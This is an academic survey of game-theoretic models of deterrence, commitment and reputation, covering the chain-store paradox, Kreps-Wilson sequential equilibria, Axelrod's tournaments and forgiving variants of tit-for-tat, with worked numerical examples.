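Kavka accepts that bluffing will usually be promising and that few real situations will fit his description. David Lewis, in *Devil's Bargains* (1984), praised him for separating the paradoxical cases of deterrence from the others. Kavka thinks a challenger is likely to detect a bluff if the punisher lies badly, if the challenger is shrewd and knows the punisher well, or if the punisher is a group that decides collectively. A government's secret plan not to retaliate could leak or be discovered by spies. But to show that this applies to nuclear deterrence, he relies on writers on strategy who say that only a real intention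 will work, and he gives no figures for how often bluffs are detected. Gauthier likewise limits his argument to situations where sincerity serves a person better than deception, which he thinks are common enough to matter.

Kavka also argues that a punisher can bluff while trying to acquire a real intention to follow through, and go on bluffing if it fails. But if the attempt succeeds and the challenger would have believed the bluff anyway, the punisher has raised its expected loss from 1 to 3.

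A visible commitment device may do better than either resolve or a bluff, because the challenger doesn't have to guess what the punisher intends. If the device cut the chance of an attack to 0.02, the expected loss would be 0.02 × 30 = 0.6. The device must bring that chance below 1 in 30 to beat a bluff that is as convincing as a sincere threat. The case for binding is therefore strongest when the challenger can inspect the commitment for itself.

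### Commitments that a challenger cannot see clearly

Small errors in observing a commitment may, in theory, destroy its value. The economist Kyle Bagwell showed this in 1995 for games in which the players know each other's payoffs. For example, suppose that in the entry game the monopolist can pay 0.1 for a device that forces it to fight. The entrant gets a report on whether the monopolist has bought the device, but the report is wrong 1 time in 100.

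If the entrant is sure that the monopolist has bought the device, it will dismiss a report to the contrary as a rare error and stay out. The monopolist can then save 0.1 by not buying the device, since the entrant will stay out anyway. The entrant foresees this, concludes that the monopolist has not bought it, dismisses any report of a purchase as an error, and enters. The report has no influence even though it is right 99 times in 100, because the entrant trusts its own reasoning about the monopolist more.

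Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, extend the result to the chain store. In their model, the monopolist can, with a small probability, irrevocably commit to a plan for every town, and entrants receive a slightly unreliable report of the plan. Suppose the plan includes fighting, and consider the last town where the monopolist would fight. It will face entry in every later town anyway, so fighting in this one wouldn't deter any later entrant. It would therefore plan to fight here only if it expected the entrant to stay out. But a monopolist without a commitment would behave the same way in every earlier town and then give way in this one. The entrant has therefore learned nothing about which kind it faces, still thinks a commitment unlikely, and enters. The monopolist would do better to leave the fight out of its plan. The same argument applies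 to any plan that includes a fight, so entrants enter every town and the monopolist never fights.

The argument assumes that the monopolist does not choose its commitment at random. In the example with the device, there is also an equilibrium in which the monopolist buys the device 99 per cent of the time. A report that it has not bought it is then as likely to be true as false. An entrant that receives such a report enters about 5 per cent of the time, and this small risk is enough to make the device worth buying. The monopolist earns about 1.9, almost exactly the 2 it would get from a perfectly visible commitment, minus the cost of the device.

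Adolph and Wolfstetter (2003) note in the published version of their paper that Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens proposed a principle for choosing among equilibria that favours the one in which commitment keeps its value. In the earlier version, they called this principle unusual, because it rejects an equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by changing its plan. Game theorists have not settled the point by logic alone. The negative result, however, needs an entrant so certain of the monopolist's plan that evidence cannot move it, and a real challenger that sees troops arriving at a border is unlikely to reason in this way. Schelling himself held that a commitment gives up flexibility for nothing unless the other side can see and understand it fully. (Source code that the challenger can read might come close to this standard.)

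### Challengers that refuse to give in

A challenger can bind itself too. According to Schelling, its best defence is to act before the punisher makes the threat, since the punisher then has nothing left to deter. It may also commit itself irrevocably to the act, share the expected damage with others, or make itself impossible to reach. Schelling suggests, not entirely seriously, that a law confining a kidnapped person's friends and relatives would make ransoms hard to collect. Some trucks carry a sign stating that the driver does not control the alarm and lock, so threatening him is pointless. The challenger has to take these steps before the punisher commits itself, because disbelieving a binding threat doesn't help once it has arrived.

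A challenger could adopt a policy of ignoring threats whose only purpose is to influence it. If punishers know the policy, they gain nothing by binding themselves. The challenger should still heed what Schelling calls warnings, which state what the punisher would do anyway. For example, a lender that repossesses houses to recover its money will do so whatever the borrower's policy is.

A challenger that refuses every threat loses a lot if some punishers bind themselves anyway, but it can make binding unprofitable without refusing every time. In the entry game, a punisher bound to fight earns 2 if the challenger stays out and −1 if it enters. If the challenger stays out with probability *y*, the punisher earns 2*y* − (1 − *y*) = 3*y* − 1 on average. Without binding itself, it would face entry, give way and earn 0. Binding is unprofitable if *y* is below 1/3, so the challenger must enter slightly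 more than two times in three. The challenger can refuse less often if the punisher would lose more by fighting. If the punisher lost 98 in a fight instead of 1, entering just over 2 per cent of the time would be enough.

Such a policy has its own credibility problem. Once a punisher has bound itself, the challenger loses 1/2 by entering and nothing by staying out, so it would rather make an exception and stay out. A punisher whose threat has failed has the same incentive not to follow through. The policy works only if punishers learn of it before they commit themselves and believe that the challenger will keep to it. The challenger also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of the punisher's payoffs, because if it underestimates what the punisher stands to gain, it will refuse too rarely.

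The policy can be worth having if it influences some punishers, even though others ignore it. When a punisher decides not to bind itself, the challenger can enter and gain 1/2. When a punisher binds itself regardless, the challenger enters about two times in three and loses 1/3 on average. The policy therefore beats always giving in, which yields 0, as long as fewer than 60 per cent of punishers bind themselves regardless. If the challenger entered every time, that limit would be 50 per cent.

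The punisher wants to bind itself to be firm whatever the challenger does, so that the challenger will yield, and the challenger has a similar reason to bind itself, so that the punisher won't threaten. Whoever visibly commits first has the advantage, but each may commit before learning what the other has done. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by letter in a society where certain words are absolutely binding. If the buyer has signed a final offer of $16,000 and the seller a final demand for $19,000 before either letter arrives, there is no sale, although both would have gained from any price in between. In the entry game, a punisher bound to fight and a challenger bound to enter get −1 and −1/2. Schelling expected people who recognize this danger to be more reluctant to commit themselves. A commitment that can still be undone reduces the damage from such a clash, but a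 challenger that knows it can be undone has less reason to believe the threat.

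## The view that looking committed is enough

On the third view, a punisher that faces a series of challengers doesn't need a commitment device, as long as the challengers are unsure whether it would mind fighting. Earlier economists had asked what a monopolist could do in advance, such as building spare capacity, to make a price war its best reply to entry. Kreps and Wilson answer that in a repeated game such steps need only make a price war possible and perhaps make entrants think it more likely that the monopolist would want one. Entrants may be deterred by "the appearance and not the reality" of a profitable fight.

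### The model

Kreps and Wilson keep Selten's finite series of challengers but number them backwards, so challenger 1 is the last. An ordinary punisher, which they call weak, has the payoffs used so far. The commitment type, which they call strong, gets 0 for fighting and −1 for giving way, so it does better by fighting every challenger, including the last. Only the punisher knows its own type, and the challengers start out believing that it is strong with probability *p*.

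Subgame perfection is too weak a test when players are unsure what kind of opponent they face, so Kreps and Wilson use a related concept, sequential equilibrium. At every point in the game, each player's plan must be the best one given the player's beliefs at that point, and those beliefs must follow from the players' plans by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

In the equilibrium they find, the strong punisher always fights. The weak punisher gives way to challenger 1, since nobody is left to deter. Against any earlier challenger *n*, it fights for certain if its reputation is at least *b*ⁿ⁻¹. If its reputation *p* is lower than that, it fights with probability

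(1 − *b*ⁿ⁻¹)*p* / ((1 − *p*)*b*ⁿ⁻¹).

This formula makes the weak punisher fight just often enough for a fight to raise its reputation from *p* to *b*ⁿ⁻¹. Let *x* be the overall chance of a fight, counting both types. By Bayes' rule, the reputation after a fight is *p*/*x*, so *x* = *p*/*b*ⁿ⁻¹. Challenger *n* stays out when *x* is greater than *b*, which means when *p* is greater than *b*ⁿ, and enters when *p* is less than *b*ⁿ.

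If *p* equals *b*ⁿ, the challenger is indifferent, and in equilibrium it stays out with probability 1/*a*. The weak punisher is then indifferent too. A fight costs it 1 and puts the next challenger in the same position, so that challenger stays out with probability 1/*a*. The punisher gains *a* when that happens, which is an average gain of 1. If the weak punisher fought more often, a fight would be weaker evidence of strength, the next challenger would enter anyway, and fighting would not pay. If it fought less often, a fight would be strong enough evidence to keep the next challenger out for certain, and the punisher would want to fight every time.

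### Twenty challengers

Suppose that there are 20 challengers, with *p* = 1/10, *b* = 1/2 and *a* = 2. The powers of 1/2 fall below 1/10 at the fourth, since 1/8 is 0.125 and 1/16 is 0.0625. Challengers 20 to 4 therefore stay out and challenger 3 enters. As long as nobody has entered, the punisher's reputation stays at 10 per cent, and each challenger can expect the following:

| Challenger | Chance that a weak punisher fights | Overall chance of a fight | Challenger's choice |
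|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 5 | 1 | 1 | Stays out |
| 4 | 7/9 | 0.8 | Stays out |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.4 | Enters |

The overall chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.8 for challenger 4, which is more than enough to keep that challenger out. For challenger 3, the chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4, so entering is worth 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 on average. If the punisher gives way to challenger 3, its reputation falls to 0 and the last two challengers enter unopposed. If it fights, its reputation rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4.

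When the punisher's reputation is 1/4, challenger 2 is indifferent between entering and staying out, and it stays out half the time. If challenger 2 stays out, the punisher collects 2, but its reputation remains 1/4, which is too low to keep out challenger 1. If challenger 2 enters, a weak punisher again fights with probability 1/3. The overall chance of a fight is then 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which is why challenger 2 is indifferent. A fight raises the punisher's reputation to 1/2, and challenger 1 then stays out half the time. If challenger 1 enters, a weak punisher gives way.

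The weak punisher earns 2 from each of challengers 20 to 4, or 34 in all. Its expected payoff from the last three is 0. If it gives way to challenger 3, it gets 0 from then on. If it fights, it loses 1 and has an even chance of collecting 2 from challenger 2. If challenger 2 enters instead, the punisher faces the same kind of choice again, which is worth 0, so fighting challenger 3 is also worth 0 on average. Its expected total is therefore 34, compared with 0 if the challengers knew it was weak. Selten's plan of deterring early entrants now works, because the challengers have a reason to believe the threat.

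Even a tiny suspicion can be enough. With *b* = 1/2, halving *p* lets in roughly one more challenger at the end of the series. At *p* = 1/1,000, challengers 20 to 10 still stay out, and the weak punisher earns 22. In a very long series, the last few rounds have little effect on the weak punisher's average payoff, so it approaches the full 2 per challenger for any *p* above zero, compared with 0 at *p* = 0.

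The length of the series matters much more when the market is tempting. With *b* = 0.9 and *p* = 1/10, *b*ⁿ first falls below *p* at *n* = 22. With 20 challengers, the first would therefore enter despite a 74 per cent overall chance of a fight, and the weak punisher would gain nothing from its reputation.

### Threats that nobody tests

The punisher never has to fight any of the first 17 challengers in the worked example, but it would fight if one of them entered. Suppose challenger 12 entered by mistake. A weak punisher that fought would lose 1 and then earn 16 from challengers 11 to 4, while one that gave way would earn 0 from that point on, so it would fight. The early challengers can work this out, so they stay away.

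A weak punisher lets offences pass at the end, but by then it has collected its 34. It gives way to challenger 3 two times in three, so it often gets through the whole series without a fight.

A punisher that secretly meant to give way every time would also earn 34, provided that the challengers believed the equilibrium and never made a mistake. But if each of the first 17 challengers had a 5 per cent chance of entering by accident, and nobody allowed for this, the bluffer would expect about 22, because all the remaining challengers would enter after its first surrender. A punisher that fought as the equilibrium requires would expect about 31.5. In this model, a weak punisher should therefore actually be ready to fight until near the end, and being ready reduces its payoff little because challengers rarely test it.

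### Milgrom and Roberts on predation

No early challenger enters in this equilibrium, so it cannot explain price wars against early entrants. Milgrom and Roberts offer a model in which such wars do occur. Their challengers differ in what they could earn elsewhere, and some could earn so little that they would enter even if they were certain of a fight. Their incumbents differ in how much a fight costs them, but none profits directly from fighting. The challengers instead suspect that the incumbent may be following a mechanical rule. They assign a small probability ε to a rule of fighting every entrant, and another small probability to a rule of giving way.

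An ordinary incumbent in this model fights if its cost of fighting is below a cut-off. The cut-off is high when many markets remain to protect and falls as fewer are left, until no ordinary incumbent would fight in the last market. At the start, a challenger with poor alternatives may test the incumbent, since it might be the kind that always gives way. If the incumbent fights, its reputation jumps, and later challengers think another fight is certain or nearly certain. After that, only challengers with very little to lose enter, until few markets remain. The incumbent will bear a higher cost to gain this reputation if it expects to use it more often or sooner.

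Milgrom and Roberts also work out how many entries an incumbent could face if it always fights. Suppose that unopposed entry is worth 1 to a challenger, entry followed by a fight is worth 0, and every challenger could earn at least 0.75 elsewhere. A challenger then enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/4, so each fight multiplies the probability that the incumbent is the mechanical fighter by more than four. If that probability starts at 1 in 1,000, there can be at most four entries, because a fifth fight would raise it above 1. A starting probability of one in a million allows at most nine entries, and one in a billion allows at most 14, however many markets there are.

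These limits apply to an incumbent that fights every time, and they assume that no challenger would enter if it were sure of a fight. Under those assumptions, an incumbent with thousands of markets would need to fight only a handful of times, even if challengers were almost certain at first that it was ordinary. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that incumbents will seldom have to carry out the threat, and that competition authorities should not dismiss predatory pricing as irrational where a firm has several similar markets.

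Milgrom and Roberts's evidence from real markets is only suggestive. They cite an account of IBM's pricing against makers of equipment that plugged into its computers, which suggests that IBM feared a mild response would encourage more entrants. But a firm might cut prices to keep its customers, and Milgrom and Roberts admit that in the case of the shipping lines it is hard to tell whether any price cuts were meant to deter later entrants.

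### Cooperation despite a known last round

Reputation can also sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Backward induction predicts that ordinary players will defect in every round. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) add the assumption that the second player thinks there is a small probability *p* that the first player can only play tit-for-tat.

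Their argument is easier to follow if we rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. A lone defector then gets 2 instead of 5, and a lone cooperator gets −1/2 instead of 0. If the first player ever departs from tit-for-tat, the second learns that the first is ordinary, and both defect for the rest of the game and earn 0. Departing therefore gains the first player at most 2.

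An ordinary first player earns more by copying tit-for-tat than by departing from it if enough rounds remain. The second player can cooperate until the first defects, and defect from then on. With *n* rounds to go, this earns *n* against a true tit-for-tat player and at least −1/2 against an ordinary one, so the second player expects at least *pn* − 1/2. Its equilibrium strategy must earn at least that much. A first player that copies tit-for-tat finishes within 2.5 of the second player's total, because tit-for-tat answers every defection with another. Its payoff from copying therefore also grows with *n*, while the gain from departing stays at 2.

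From this, Kreps and colleagues show that the first player is certain to copy tit-for-tat while more than a certain number of rounds remain. With these payoffs and *p* = 1/10, that number is 62, so in a game of 1,000 rounds an ordinary first player would play tit-for-tat for at least the first 938. The number of rounds in which either player defects also has an upper limit, which depends on *p* and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

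The true number of defections may be much smaller than these limits. For one set of payoffs, the formula allows defection in the last ten rounds even when the second player is certain to be facing tit-for-tat, although that player should then defect only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller later tested the model in the laboratory (*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*).

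The second player doesn't have to be fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the second player knows that the first is ordinary, but the first isn't sure that the second knows. The first player then copies tit-for-tat, hoping to deceive the second, and the second pretends to be deceived because it also gains from the cooperation.

To keep this reputation, the first player must punish as well as cooperate. If the second player defects and the first still cooperates, the first has departed from tit-for-tat just as clearly as if it had defected unprovoked. In equilibrium, the first player therefore answers every defection with a defection. In the equilibria that are best for the players, nobody defects until near the end, so the threat goes untested for most of the game, as in the entry game.

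### How much depends on the assumed types

A critic can object that these results depend on what the theorist assumes challengers suspect. Challengers who suspect that the punisher loves fighting stay out. If they suspect only that it may always give in, the punisher gains nothing by confirming this. If they thought it might be committed to fighting all but every tenth challenger, an ordinary punisher would have reason to imitate that pattern instead.

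Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a general version of this objection. A theorist can obtain approximately every outcome that the folk theorem allows in the endless game by varying the kind of irrationality that players suspect, however small its probability. The predictions of reputation models therefore depend on which types the theorist includes, though these models had seemed to avoid the folk theorem's lack of predictive power. Kreps and Wilson had suspected this, and conceded that game theory offers no way to choose which doubts to assume. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a similarly wide range of outcomes is possible when players have a very small doubt about the number of rounds.

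Fudenberg and Maskin note that the models remain useful to anyone willing to argue that some kinds of irrationality are more likely than others. That argument is reasonable for threats. Milgrom and Roberts list several ordinary reasons why a challenger might suspect that an incumbent will always fight. The incumbent may be protecting interests in a larger contest, may have already bound itself to fight, may have many managers who don't pursue a single goal, or may be wrong about how challengers will react. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) points out that in the endless entry game, the possibility of such an incumbent leaves only the equilibria in which a very patient incumbent gets its highest payoff.

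Another worry is that a player who can only follow a fixed plan is artificial. A preference for fighting is easy to express in the payoffs of a single round, but a preference for tit-for-tat is harder to express this way because tit-for-tat depends on what happened in the previous round. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show that a player who maximizes the sum of its payoffs can behave like any commitment type if it has suitable beliefs about those payoffs. This addresses the objection that commitment types are irrational better than the objection that they are artificial, because the beliefs are intricate and the construction relies on players who do not know their own payoffs.

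Weinstein and Yildiz also find that, in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma, reputation has no effect if everyone knows that the payoffs are close to the standard ones, however long the game lasts. A similar limit applies to the entry game. Suppose that challengers are unsure whether a fight costs the punisher 0.9 or 1.1, but everyone knows that it costs something and that the punisher responds to costs. The punisher will then give way to the last challenger, and Selten's induction still goes through. For reputation to matter, there has to be some chance, even if only in the minds of other challengers, that the punisher would fight when there is nobody left to deter, and doubt about how much it dislikes fighting is not enough.

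### What challengers conclude from a surprise

Bayes' rule doesn't determine how to interpret an act that had no chance of happening, so some equilibria depend on strange interpretations. Kreps and Wilson give an example with two challengers, *b* = 1/2 and a probability of 2/3 that the punisher is strong. Both types of punisher give way to the first challenger, even though the strong type enjoys fighting. They do so because the second challenger would treat a fight as a sign of weakness and lower its probability that the punisher is strong from 2/3 to 1/4.

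They reject this equilibrium because a strong punisher is at least as likely as a weak one to fight unexpectedly. If fighting can never leave the punisher with a worse reputation than giving way would, all equilibria lead to the same play as theirs, except when *p* exactly equals a power of *b*. This restriction seems reasonable for price wars, but it might fail where people read a violent response as a sign of panic.

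The challengers' reaction to an unexpected surrender matters more for deterrence. Kreps and Wilson assume that surrender destroys the punisher's reputation for good, but note that a milder reaction can also support the equilibrium. In the worked example, suppose challenger 12 enters by mistake, the punisher gives way, and its reputation falls from 10 to 5 per cent. Challengers 11 to 5 would still stay out, so the punisher would earn 14 from then on. Fighting would have earned it 15, so it still prefers to fight. If its reputation fell only to 8 per cent, challenger 4 would stay out too, and giving way would earn 16. A weak punisher would then surrender, and early challengers would foresee this and enter.

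The dividing line in this example is 1/16, or 6.25 per cent. A lapse must therefore damage the punisher's reputation enough that it loses more than it would have by fighting, but the lapse need not destroy the reputation. Near the end of the series, there is less freedom in choosing how far a lapse lowers the reputation. Kreps and Wilson's weak punisher sometimes gives way to challengers 4 to 1, and the strong one never does, so Bayes' rule sends the reputation to zero after a surrender. They admit that they have made reputation easy to destroy, and thereby more valuable: "The power of reputation seems to be positively related to its fragility."

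### When the challenger has a reputation too

A punisher is in a much weaker position if a single challenger keeps coming back and might itself be committed. Kreps and Wilson suppose that the challenger is strong with probability *s*, meaning that it gains by entering even if the punisher fights. A weak challenger then has a reason to keep entering, since the punisher may take it for a strong one and give way. This leads to a contest of endurance. In each round, a weak player either gives in, which reveals its weakness and loses it the rest of the game, or endures another fight in the hope that the other side will give in first.

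Each side must give in often enough to keep the other willing to fight on. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 1/2, a weak punisher loses 1 in each round of fighting and would gain 2 in every remaining round if the challenger gave in. With 20 rounds left, fighting on is just worthwhile if the challenger has a 1/40 chance of giving in per round. A weak challenger loses 1/2 per round and would gain 1/2 in every remaining round if the punisher gave in, so it needs that chance to be 1/20. As the fight continues, each side becomes more convinced that the other is strong.

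Kreps and Wilson solve a version of this game in which time runs continuously. The two reputations balance when *s* = *p*ᶜ, where *c* = *b*/((1 − *b*)*a*). With the payoffs used here, *c* is 1/2, so a punisher whose reputation is 10 per cent is evenly matched with a challenger whose reputation is √0.1, or about 32 per cent. If the starting reputations are out of balance, the weaker side may give in at once.

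Suppose that both players' reputations start at 10 per cent, with a game equivalent to 20 rounds. The challenger is then at a disadvantage, because it has less to gain relative to what it loses by fighting. It gives in immediately with a probability of about 68 per cent, in which case the punisher earns the full 40. Otherwise the fight begins, and a weak player on either side expects 0 from it, because the losses cancel out the possible gains. The weak punisher's expected payoff is therefore about 27, compared with 40 in the continuous version without doubts about the challenger. If the challenger's reputation started at 50 per cent instead, the punisher would give in immediately with a probability of 60 per cent, and a weak punisher's expected payoff would be 0.

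With the same numbers, a fight that starts has an even chance of lasting more than seven of the 20 rounds, and two weak players could fight for up to 18. Fights are rare when both sides start with very small reputations. If each starts at 1 in 1,000, the challenger gives in at once about 97 per cent of the time. Long fights arise when each side has good reason to think the other might never yield.

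Milgrom and Roberts think this model closely matches several features of an American coffee war. When Procter & Gamble brought its Folger's brand into eastern markets where Maxwell House was established, fierce price wars followed. They suggest these wars may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision to stop expanding and stay out of New York City.

Such a war can occur only if both sides have a future to protect. If the punisher faces a succession of different challengers who each play once, a weak challenger has little reason to endure a fight for the benefit of later ones. Kreps and Wilson find that if all the challengers are of the same type, a weak first challenger nearly always stays out, which reveals that the rest are weak too. A weak punisher will often fight the first few entrants to keep weak challengers from pretending to be strong.

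*Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2025) adds a way to end the contest. Two parties each demand a share of a prize. A justified party never accepts less than its demand, and an unjustified party may pretend to be justified. Either can give in, and one may also be able to issue an ultimatum that leads to a court, an arbitrator or a war if the other does not yield. A justified party issues an ultimatum whenever it can, so an unjustified party sometimes issues one as a bluff to appear justified.

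Being able to issue an ultimatum can hurt a party. Each period without one may count as evidence that the party's claim is weak, which slows the growth of its reputation. Ekmekci and Zhang find that an unjustified party may gain from the opportunity only if its starting reputation is neither very low nor very high. When both sides are almost certainly unjustified, the opportunity never helps the party that has it, and it leads to a worse settlement if it arises often.

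## The view that a punisher should forgive some offences

The fourth view is that a punisher should leave some offences unpunished, or keep its punishments short, so that a single accident does not start a lasting feud. It is hard to do this without making offences profitable. Game theorists have studied the problem mostly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

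### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play this game against each other. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random, and the program with the highest average score won. The first tournament attracted 14 entries, and tit-for-tat won. That result was well known by the time Axelrod held a second tournament with 63 programs, and tit-for-tat won again.

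Tit-for-tat never scores more than its opponent in a match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so at best it recovers what it lost. It won because so many other programs cooperated with it. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it never defects first, retaliates at once, goes back to cooperating as soon as the other player does, and is simple enough for others to understand.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving program code to run again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the reruns, and a program by Otto Borufsen won most of the others. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat but has ways of ending a cycle of retaliation. It also checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent seems hostile or random.

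The field suited tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average, and Knight and colleagues note that many entrants had designed theirs to work well with rules like tit-for-tat. When they enlarged the field to 272 strategies, most of the top places went to strategies that researchers had trained by computer, not designed by hand, and these exploited weaker opponents. The best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th. The tournaments therefore support tit-for-tat as a good policy among players who are mostly willing to cooperate, but not as the best policy against everyone.

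### What one mistake does

In Axelrod's tournaments, a program that chose to cooperate always did. Suppose instead that two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one of them defects by accident. In the next round, the second player copies the defection while the first copies the second's earlier cooperation. They then swap roles every round, alternating between payoffs of 5 and 0 and each averaging 2.5 per round, until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to lead them into mutual defection as back to mutual cooperation.

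In the long run, the players spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible combinations of moves. Each player cooperates half the time and earns an average of (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 per round instead of 3. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out that two players who chose at random would do equally well.

This long-run average doesn't depend on how rare mistakes are. If each player errs in 1 per cent of rounds, a pair cooperates for about 50 rounds before the first mistake, and if each errs in 0.1 per cent, for about 500. But when mistakes are rarer, each one also takes longer to undo. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat performs drastically worse even with arbitrarily little noise.

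Tit-for-tat also has a credibility problem. After an accidental defection, the injured player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on if it retaliates, and 3 in every round if it lets the offence pass. The player does better by retaliating only if its discount factor δ is below 2/3. But the threat deters a deliberate defection only if δ is at least 2/3, because the defector gains 2 at once and loses 3 a round later. Players patient enough to be deterred by the threat would therefore rather not carry it out, except when δ is exactly 2/3 and they are indifferent.

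### How much a punisher can forgive

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity, and he showed that this need not expose a player to exploitation. The biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund later studied the same idea under the name generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that always cooperates after the other player cooperates and cooperates with probability *q* after a defection. With *q* = 0 it is ordinary tit-for-tat, and with *q* = 1 it never punishes.

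The limit on *q* comes from comparing what an offender gains and loses. Suppose that the players are very patient and that one of them defects once and then returns to cooperation. It gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, in which case the offender gets 0 instead of 3. After that, both cooperate again. The offence doesn't pay as long as 2 ≤ 3(1 − *q*), so

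*q* ≤ 1/3.

An offender that defects in every round gets 5 whenever the generous player forgives it and 1 otherwise. Its average is 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which is below 3 if *q* is below 1/2. Occasional offences are harder to deter than constant ones. At *q* = 0.4, a constant defector would average 2.6, but a player that defected in every other round would average 3.1.

The table shows how two generous players do against each other if each makes mistakes in 1 per cent of rounds. The last two columns show how much an exploiter could earn from a generous player if neither made mistakes.

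| Chance of forgiving (*q*) | Rounds in which each cooperates | Average payoff | Exploiter defecting every other round | Exploiter always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.25 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 2.91 | 2.65 | 1.40 |
| 1/3 | 97% | 2.97 | 3.00 | 2.33 |
| 1/2 | 98% | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 99% | 2.99 | 4.00 | 5.00 |

At *q* = 1/3, each accidental defection leads to two more on average, since each defection provokes another with probability 2/3, and 2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2. A mistake rate of 1 per cent therefore produces defection in about 3 per cent of rounds. Forgiving a small share of offences brings most of the benefit. A punisher that forgives one offence in ten already earns 2.91, with a wide margin for error if it has misjudged what the other side gains by offending.

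Impatience lowers the limit because the retaliation comes a round later than the gain. The condition becomes 2 ≤ 3δ(1 − *q*), or

*q* ≤ 1 − 2/(3δ).

With δ = 0.9, the punisher can forgive about 26 per cent of offences and still deter them, and with δ = 0.8 about 17 per cent. At δ = 2/3 the punisher can't forgive any, and below that even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter.

The limit is higher when cooperation is more valuable. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) uses a version of the game in which a cooperator pays a cost *c* to give the other player a benefit *b*. For very patient players, the limit is then 1 − *c*/*b*, so a punisher can forgive half of all offences if the benefit is twice the cost and three-quarters if it is four times the cost. Exactly at the limit, the other player's long-run payoff is the same whatever it does, because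 each act of cooperation costs it *c* and brings back *c* on average. Two generous players at the limit therefore lose nothing by punishing each other, though they gain nothing either. This is just enough to remove the credibility problem of strict tit-for-tat in this version of the game.

### Whether players learn to forgive

The calculation shows how much forgiveness is safe, but it doesn't show that players will adopt that amount. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, players imitated whichever strategies earned the most, and populations usually ended in constant defection. Occasionally tit-for-tat became established, and generous tit-for-tat then replaced it and resisted defectors. When Imhof and Nowak added random mutations, populations kept moving back and forth between cooperation and defection.

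Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players who each repeatedly adjusted their own strategy in whichever direction would most increase their payoff against the whole population, instead of imitating each other. Forgiveness collapsed first because many of the initial players exploited it. If all the players learned at the same speed, they ended in constant defection. If their speeds varied, the slow learners kept answering cooperation with cooperation, and the population eventually moved to tit-for-tat and then to generous tit-for-tat, with forgiveness at the limit of 1 − *c*/*b*. As average forgiveness approached that limit, a few players began to exploit it, and most of the others became slightly less forgiving.

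Forgiveness in these models spreads only after retaliation has made defection unattractive. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion for a game in which players take turns to move. Players using its successful strategy respond to a defection by defecting once, then try to cooperate again. In simulations where players sometimes made mistakes, this strategy made up more than half of the population in the cooperative equilibrium, but it failed if cooperation was not valuable enough or if exploiters already dominated.

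### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

Generous tit-for-tat ends a feud by having the injured player give up its retaliation, whereas contrite tit-for-tat has the player at fault accept the retaliation. A player that defects by mistake cooperates in the next round while the other player punishes it, and does not retaliate for that punishment. The injured player always retaliates, so an offender has no chance of escaping punishment.

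*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* used tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis to compare generous and contrite tit-for-tat. The generous version was highly effective when the other players had not adapted to noise, while the contrite version was even better at quickly restoring cooperation when they had adapted. But contrition works only if the player at fault knows it. If one player cooperates and the other mistakes this for a defection, the first sees the resulting punishment as an unprovoked attack, and the feud starts anyway.

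A third strategy, win-stay, lose-shift (or Pavlov), repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3 and changes it if the move earned 1 or 0. When both players use it and one defects by accident, the offender earns 5 and defects again, while the injured player earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation.

The strategies differ in who loses from an accidental defection. In the next table, both players use the same strategy and are very patient, and player A defects by accident. The changes are relative to uninterrupted cooperation.

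| Strategy | What follows the accident | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Alternating defection until the next mistake | −1/2 per round | −1/2 per round |
| Generous tit-for-tat, *q* = 1/3 | B retaliates two times in three, and A may answer | 0 on average | −3 on average |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | B defects once and A accepts it | −1 | −1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect once | 0 | −5 |

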